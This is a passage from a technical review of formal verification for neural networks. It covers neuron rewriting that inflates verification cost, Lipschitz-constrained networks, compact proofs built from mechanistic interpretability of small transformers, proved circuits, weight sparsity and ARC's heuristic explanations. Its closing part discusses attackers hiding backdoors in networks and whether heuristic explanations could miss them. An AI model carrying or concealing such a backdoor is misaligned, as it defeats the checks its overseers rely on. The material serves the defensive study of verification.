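Rewriting a network can also make it harder to verify. Take a neuron whose weighted sum z always lies between 1 and 3. This neuron is stable. But for every z,

z = ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2,

so an engineer could replace the neuron with the two on the right. Both are unstable, because z − 2 ranges from −1 to 1. Applying one more ReLU to the result makes the two versions agree even for values of z outside the range.

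The change matters as soon as a proof depends on how z relates to something else. Let z = x + 2, with x between −1 and 1, and let the network output

y = ReLU(x + 2) − x.

In the original form, the neuron is linear and the verifier computes y = 2 exactly. In the rewritten form, the triangle relaxation allows ReLU(x) to be ½ and ReLU(−x) to be 0 when x = 0. This raises the upper bound on y to 2.5, so the verifier must split the problem into cases to prove that y stays below 2.2. Rewriting 30 neurons with separate inputs this way can increase the number of cases from one to 2³⁰, about a billion, without changing what the network computes.

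ReluSplitter automates this general kind of rewriting and was used to make the benchmark of rewritten networks mentioned in the opening section. Li and Nguyen built it because many existing benchmarks had become too easy, or were too hard, to reveal differences between modern verifiers. Their 2026 benchmark contains original and rewritten networks for aircraft advisories and image classification, and allows verifiers three times as long on the rewritten ones.

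Ladner and colleagues report that seven tools each found 24 counterexamples among the 120 questions, but the number of proofs ranged from 9 to 96. This fits how the tools work, since an attack only runs the network and follows its gradients, so rewriting hardly affects it, whereas a proof depends on bounds for individual neurons. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 questions, so the best verifiers could handle this amount of rewriting. The totals mix original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how much rewriting slowed each tool.

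The number of unstable neurons, which earlier looked like the best counterpart to a small backdoor, therefore depends on how a network represents its function. A high number may only mean that the network represents a simple function in a complicated way. A verifier could try to find a simpler equivalent network before searching, much as SAT solvers simplify their formulas. It would easily detect the pair of neurons above, but there is no reason to expect training to leave redundancy in such an obvious form.

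This partly supports the optimists, because some of the difficulty of verifying trained networks may be accidental and removable. It also explains why training can have such a large effect with so little loss of accuracy on easy tasks. Xiao and colleagues' digit networks were almost as accurate after the changes as before, which suggests that training mostly replaced one representation with another that was easier to verify. On photographs, where accuracy fell by up to ten points, training must also have changed the function the networks computed.

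### Limiting how fast the output can change

Proving robustness takes almost no computation for Lipschitz-constrained networks. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never moves the output by more than L·d. ReLU has constant 1, and a whole network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. In an ordinary network that product is usually too large to be useful. But engineers can force each layer's constant to be at most 1, for example by keeping its weight matrix close to a rotation, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

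Proving robustness takes one run of the network and a comparison of the two highest scores. Moving the image by a distance ε can change the gap between two scores by at most √2·ε. If the right label's score is 0.3 above the next highest, no image within a distance of 0.3/√2, or about 0.21, can receive another label. The proof needs no search, and the computation it requires grows no faster than the computation needed to run the network.

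The guarantee limits the Euclidean distance between images rather than the change to each pixel. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing each by 2/255 gives a total distance of √3072·2/255, or about 0.43. Researchers usually report Lipschitz results for CIFAR-10 at a distance of 36/255, or about 0.14, which does not cover every image whose values each change by at most 2/255. These results are therefore not comparable with those for MTL-IBP.

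A low Lipschitz constant does not in itself limit accuracy. Dividing all of a classifier's scores by L reduces its constant from L to 1 and leaves every label unchanged, but it also shrinks the top score's lead over the others, on which the proof depends. Requiring large leads reduces accuracy, and so does constraining every layer separately, which rules out networks whose layers stretch their inputs but whose overall output changes slowly. As with interval bounds, the simple proof method excludes some functions that are robust.

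### Whether the accuracy cost is fundamental

Researchers disagree about how much of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. In 2018, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task on which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. One feature of the input is fairly reliable and hard to alter. Many others are weak clues that together identify the label almost perfectly, but a small change to each reverses what they indicate. A highly accurate classifier has to use the weak clues, so an attacker can mislead it by changing them slightly.

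Real images may not be like this. In 2020, Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues found that images of different classes in standard datasets were more than twice the usual perturbation radius apart. The boxes around them therefore do not overlap, so some function labels every box correctly. Maximilian Baader and colleagues proved the same year that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function while keeping their interval bounds as tight as desired. Together, these results mean that neither robustness nor interval arithmetic forces a loss of accuracy on those images. But they do not limit how large such a network must be, or show that training would find it or that it would do well on new images.

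Another test is whether the penalty has shrunk over time, since a fundamental one should not. The table compares Kaulen's standard networks with results that Matthew Mirman and colleagues obtained in 2018 by training on bounds, as listed by Xiao and colleagues.

| CIFAR-10, largest change | Accuracy, 2018 | Proved robust, 2018 | Accuracy, 2026 | Proved robust, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 2/255 | 62.0% | 52.2% | 83.5% | 66.0% |
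| about 8/255 | 54.2% | 35.2% | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The 2018 figures cover only 500 images, so they could be off by about four points, and the permitted changes were slightly smaller. At 2/255, accuracy and provable robustness both rose by well over ten points, so much of the earlier loss of accuracy came from the methods. At 8/255, the results changed little in eight years. This could mean that robustness to larger changes conflicts with accuracy, at least for networks trained on the amount of data in CIFAR-10. It could equally mean that methods based on interval bounds have reached their limit at that radius and a different way of training or proving would do better.

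## Small transformers: using interpretability to shorten proofs

The methods in the previous section change a network or its training, often making the network less accurate. They would matter less if ordinary training already left structure that a proof could use. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the algorithm a network's weights carry out, offers a way to look for that structure. A trained network has no designer who knows why it works, so a researcher has to reconstruct the reason before turning it into a proof.

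*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses interpretability to shorten proofs about the performance of a very small transformer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, funded the project.

### How the network finds the largest number

The transformer reads four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head and no ReLU neurons. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which on average gave the right answer on 99.92% of sequences.

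The attention head first gives each of the four numbers a score and converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1, with each share proportional to e^score. For each of the 64 possible answers, it then adds up a value from each number, weighted by that number's share. The model outputs the answer with the highest total.

Gross and colleagues found that a number's attention score depends almost entirely on its size and rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. Since e^1.24 is about 3.4, each number gets 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. In the sequence 10, 3, 15, 12, the 15 receives 97% of the attention. In the second stage, almost every number adds more to its own output score than to the alternatives, by an average margin of about 22. The network therefore outputs whichever number gets the most attention, which is normally the largest.

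The hard cases are sequences such as 39, 39, 40, 39. The 40 gets only about 53% of the attention, because the three 39s together get the rest. The network also contains small effects outside this mechanism, such as a slight dependence on the order of the numbers. Removing the effect of order on the attention scores barely changed accuracy.

### Shorter proofs with weaker bounds

The property to prove is that the network answers correctly on at least a given percentage of all 64⁴ (about 17 million) sequences. Like a proof about an adder, a proof of this property covers every possible input, but it allows some wrong answers.

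The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations.

A shorter proof relies on the head's output being a weighted average, which means that a sequence with several different small numbers can't do worse than the worst sequence in which a single value replaces them. To cover 7, 20, 41, 12, the proof checks sequences containing the largest number (41), the last number (12) and one other value from the sequence, such as 7, 7, 41, 12. It also assumes the least favourable order. The proof therefore checks combinations of three numbers instead of four, and it can compute most of the network's arithmetic once and reuse it. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million, and the guaranteed accuracy is still 95.3%.

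A still shorter proof has to avoid looking at three numbers together. It can group all the numbers that are well below the largest and assume the worst about the whole group, since they get little attention. It can also bound parts of the network independently, but the resulting bound can be much weaker. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but adding the separate minimums gives −10. Gross and colleagues tighten the bound by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking minimums. This change alone doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

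They devised 102 proof strategies, of which 100 are variants of this last kind. The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| two at a time, without the averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| two at a time, attention scores simplified | 2²² | 67.5% |
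| two at a time, attention scores simplified further | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

Simplifying the attention scores in the last two rows saves little or no computation overall, because the copying stage still needs a large matrix multiplication that Gross and colleagues could not avoid. They include these proofs because each one relies on more knowledge of the mechanism and leaves less for the computer to look up.

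The savings grow with sequence length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on sequences of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The three-number proof took under two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

Ordinary training therefore left structure that a proof could use, even though nobody planned it. The same proof strategies worked on all 151 networks, although people had worked out the mechanism by studying one of them. But this case is favourable because the task has a one-line specification, as multiplication does, and the network has a single layer. People also had to write the general argument by hand, much as the builders of multiplier verifiers did.

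### How unexplained errors add up

The guaranteed accuracy falls because the weights follow the mechanism only approximately. This is clearest in the attention scores, which form a 64 × 64 table that the network computes by multiplying four matrices. If the mechanism were exact, the score would depend only on the number being attended to, so every row of the table would be the same. The real table is very close to this, with a main pattern about 620 times as strong as the next one.

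A proof that uses little compute has to avoid multiplying out the four matrices. It separates the strongest patterns in each matrix from the remainder, which looks like noise, and then must bound the product of the four remainders. The table gives the results for the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely. The error is the most the remainder could change the difference between two scores in the same row.

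| Method of bounding the error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| multiply out the remainders (exact) | 1.85 |
| compare entries within rows, after removing more patterns | 5.67 |
| multiply the largest stretch of each matrix | 43 |
| compare entries within rows, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| multiply the overall sizes of the matrices | 2,732 |

On this scale, a number's score rises by about 7 for each step up. The true error is about a quarter of a step, so it hardly matters. A proof that has to allow for an error of 97, or about 14 steps, can't rule out that the network attends more to 30 than to 40. A bound of 2,732 makes the proof useless because it is larger than the whole range of scores.

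The gap arises because a worst-case bound has to assume that all the small errors push in the same direction. If 10,000 errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically around 1, but a proof that doesn't use any information about the signs has to allow for 100. With several matrices in a row, these overestimates multiply. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up in a network. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem.

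Circuits avoid it because their parts meet their specifications exactly. In the algebraic proofs about multipliers, an adder cell's outputs represent exactly the sum of its inputs, so a proof can chain a million cells without accumulating error. The voltages inside a chip are noisy too, but each gate pushes its output back towards 0 or 1, which stops the noise from spreading. Ordinary training doesn't push a neural network to correct small deviations that rarely change its answers.

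The proof also depends on how closely a network follows its mechanism. Among the 151 networks, those with attention scores closer to the ideal pattern tended to have higher guaranteed accuracy for the same type of proof. When the proof approximated the scores in the simplest way, closeness to the pattern explained about 41% of the variation in guaranteed accuracy. Training networks to match the pattern more closely might therefore allow better proofs, but Gross and colleagues did not try this.

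### Other small networks

In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to a transformer with 512 ReLU neurons that adds two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as angles on a circle, but had treated the ReLU layer as a black box.

Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral. Each neuron acts as one rectangle under a curve, and the exact area under that curve would be proportional to

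cos(k(a + b − c)),

where a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network has learned. This is largest when c is the correct sum. The proof then has to bound the difference between the rectangles and the true area, which takes a number of steps proportional to the number of neurons.

The actual error was 3% to 5% of the integral's average size, while the proved bound was 48% to 70%. A bound below 100% is informative about the layer, but this one is more than ten times too large. The gap again comes from errors accumulating in the bound. Some rectangles overestimate the area and their neighbours underestimate it, but Yip and colleagues had no computationally efficient way to prove how much these errors cancel. Their bound also covers only part of the computation, not the accuracy of the whole network.

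*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy for networks trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects into the single rearrangement with the same effect. The proof resembles an equivalence check between the trained network and an idealised version that follows the proposed mechanism exactly. The idealised network is so symmetric that running it on one input gives the margin by which the right answer outscores the others on every input. The verifier then bounds how much the trained network's outputs can differ from the idealised network's. Wherever the margin exceeds that bound, the trained network must also be right.

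Wu and colleagues tested 100 networks. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of them and took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. For about half of the networks, it guaranteed close to nothing. All the networks had the same architecture and task, so whether ordinary training left usable structure depended on the random start. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks departed from the mechanism. Among the 55 networks without the identified departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

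They also tried to build a proof from other researchers' published explanation of the same kind of network. The explanation described real patterns in the weights but left too much unspecified, so the proof could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) accordingly treats compact proofs as a way to grade interpretations, since a good interpretation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Grading may be the main use of compact proofs for now, because brute force can quickly verify networks this small.

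Scaling up would require automating the proofs. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how, using a crosscoder, which is a second network that learns to describe the activity in all layers of a model as a combination of a limited set of features. The proof follows these features from layer to layer. If a layer can stretch differences by a factor of K, then

error after the layer ≤ K · (error before it) + new error.

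If each layer can double the error it receives (K = 2) and adds a new error of 0.01, the bound after ten layers is about 10. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful bound for a single layer of neurons but not for the whole model.

Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron at once. Retraining the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised the strongest feature's share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still described the model almost as well. The language model was unchanged, so some of the apparent disorder came from how the researchers had described it.

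### Proving that a discovered circuit is right

Interpretability researchers call part of a network a "circuit" if it seems responsible for a particular behaviour. They usually test a proposed circuit by fixing the rest of the network at constant values and checking whether the behaviour survives on sample inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) replaces the samples with a proof. Katz also led the work on Reluplex.

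They build the equivalent of a miter from the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit, then use α,β-CROWN to try to prove that the two outputs stay within a chosen distance δ of each other for every input in a region. To find a small circuit, their algorithm starts from the full network and removes components one at a time, restoring any whose removal fails the check.

The result may still be larger than necessary. In one example, three components compute x2, x1 and x1, and the output combines them by exclusive-or. The two copies of x1 cancel, so the first component alone is enough. But removing only one copy breaks the circuit, so an algorithm that removes one component at a time keeps all three. Removing components this way until no single removal is possible can take a number of proofs proportional to the square of the number of components.

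Hadad and colleagues tested this on standard image networks from the verification literature. They report that circuits found by sampling can stop matching the network after a tiny change to the input, whereas their own circuits come with a guarantee against this.

Here verification supports the interpretation, whereas Gross and colleagues used interpretation to shorten verification. A proved circuit could in principle save work later, because the network must give the same answer as the circuit wherever the circuit's answer leads by more than 2δ. But proving the circuit already requires a proof about the full network, so this would save work overall only if many questions could share one circuit.

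*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves narrower facts about much larger, pretrained transformers, for example that an attention head keeps attending to the same few tokens when the input changes slightly. Bounding the network one layer at a time failed after the first layer, so the method approximates all the layers at once, around a single input. Some proofs about internal mechanisms are therefore possible at this scale, but they hold only close to the chosen input.

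### Clusters and sparse weights

Besides looking for a mechanism, researchers can measure whether training leaves a network with modules. Daniel Filan and colleagues treated neurons as nodes and weights as connections, then looked for clusters like the communities in SAT formulas. To test whether training produced the clusters, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) compared each trained network with 320 copies whose weights were randomly shuffled within each layer.

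The answer depended on the task. Every network trained on pictures of clothing was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions, as were two-thirds of those trained on digits. Of the networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, only one in ten was more clustered than all of its shuffled versions, and half were less clustered than all of theirs. Even the clustered networks remained "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". The follow-up, *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), included larger image classifiers and found that trained networks are typically more clustered than untrained ones. It also tried to increase clustering by adding a term to the training objective and by starting from already clustered weights.

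Clusters would help a verifier if so few values passed between them that a short contract could describe those values, as at the interface between two blocks of a chip. A clustering score doesn't establish this. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) warns that modules defined by graph clustering differ in important ways from the functional modules that engineers build. Highly modular SAT formulas can also have exponentially long proofs.

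Sparse weights change a network more drastically. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They looked for the smallest part of each model that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text equally well.

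One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this with nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head carries the second neuron's output to the end of the text. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

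This looks more like a designed circuit than anything else researchers have found in a trained language model. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both in training and in use. Gao and colleagues had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping them interpretable, and think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They hope instead to use sparse models to interpret ordinary ones, and have made a preliminary attempt. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the non-zero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models.

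None of these results shows faster verification. Gao and colleagues checked their circuits by freezing the rest of the model at its average activity, which is a test on examples, not a proof. The clustering studies also aimed at interpretation. The evidence that sparsity speeds up proofs comes from smaller networks, namely Xiao and colleagues' digit classifiers, where sparse weights accounted for most of the improvement in verification, and Jia and Rinard's binarized networks. Sparse transformers might benefit in the same way, because fewer connections leave fewer small errors to add up. But the largest weight-sparse models still have millions of connections, and attention multiplies values that both depend on the input, which is harder to bound than a ReLU.

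### Heuristic explanations instead of proofs

ARC drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the work it had funded. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), Jacob Hilton argues that proofs about large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, however well researchers understand the networks. A proof has to account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions unrelated to the behaviour in question. Ruling these out means proving that the network lacks some structure, and mathematicians have found such proofs extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that each digit appears equally often in π, although no evidence suggests otherwise.

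Hilton gives the example of an image network in which one neuron detects curves and passes its result to a later curve detector. To prove that the later neuron responds to curves, one would have to show that no other neuron detects the same curves and cancels the signal. A researcher would normally assume no such neuron exists until someone found one.

ARC wants to make this kind of assumption systematic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) proposes an algorithm called a heuristic estimator, which treats quantities as unrelated by default and revises its estimate whenever someone points out a relation. If two parts of a network fail on 10% and 20% of inputs, the default estimate is that both fail on 2%. Evidence that the same inputs cause both failures would raise that estimate to as much as 10%. A worst-case bound would have to use 10% from the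 start.

Hilton reports that a heuristic explanation of the network that finds the largest number gave an estimate much closer to the network's true accuracy than the proofs did. The explanation roughly followed the three-number proof but estimated the error terms instead of bounding them. Estimating is the natural remedy for errors that accumulate only in the worst case, and Gross and colleagues also suggest it for future work.

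ARC compares explanations by measuring, in bits, how much coincidence each one leaves unexplained. Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs that outputs "true" on all 256 input combinations.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| the last gate is an OR, which is true three-quarters of the time | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
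| one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The best explanation here is also a proof. An equivalence checker could find it because every signal in one half of the circuit is the opposite of a signal in the other. ARC expects this to be the exception. For a circuit that scrambles its inputs like a cryptographic hash function, the best available explanation may be that the output behaves as if random.

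The first objection is that nobody has a satisfactory heuristic estimator. Christiano, Neyman and Xu pose the open problem of finding one that accepts sound uses of the presumption of independence and rejects spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) proposes one requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. ARC uses the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 to √120 to illustrate how estimates should change. The initial estimate is 20 · 4.5 = 90. Computing the first digit, a 5, should raise it to 90.5, and after all 20 computations the estimate should be exact. The rules are much less clear for arguments about neural networks. The bit count also depends on what one treats as random. In Hilton's example, the OR gate accounts for one bit only because he assumes that every two-input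 gate is either an AND or an OR.

A more serious objection is that rare failures, which matter most to someone who wants assurance about a dangerous system, may come from relations that nobody has noticed. An attacker who hides a backdoor in a network creates such a relation on purpose. A proof rules out the backdoor even if nobody thought to look for it, but a heuristic explanation can miss it if the search for structure was incomplete. Hilton acknowledges that conclusions from heuristic explanations remain open to revision. ARC plans to develop the explanation alongside the network during training, so that it can account for how the network formed, including any backdoors.

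Hilton's case against proofs also concerns networks with many incidental interactions, which ordinary training produces. It is weaker for networks whose training or architecture removes those interactions, as certified training partly does. Even for ordinary networks, the failure of current bounds doesn't show that no short proofs exist. Researchers once wrongly drew that conclusion about multipliers. But multipliers had exact rules to discover, and the errors that make these proofs fail may follow no rule.
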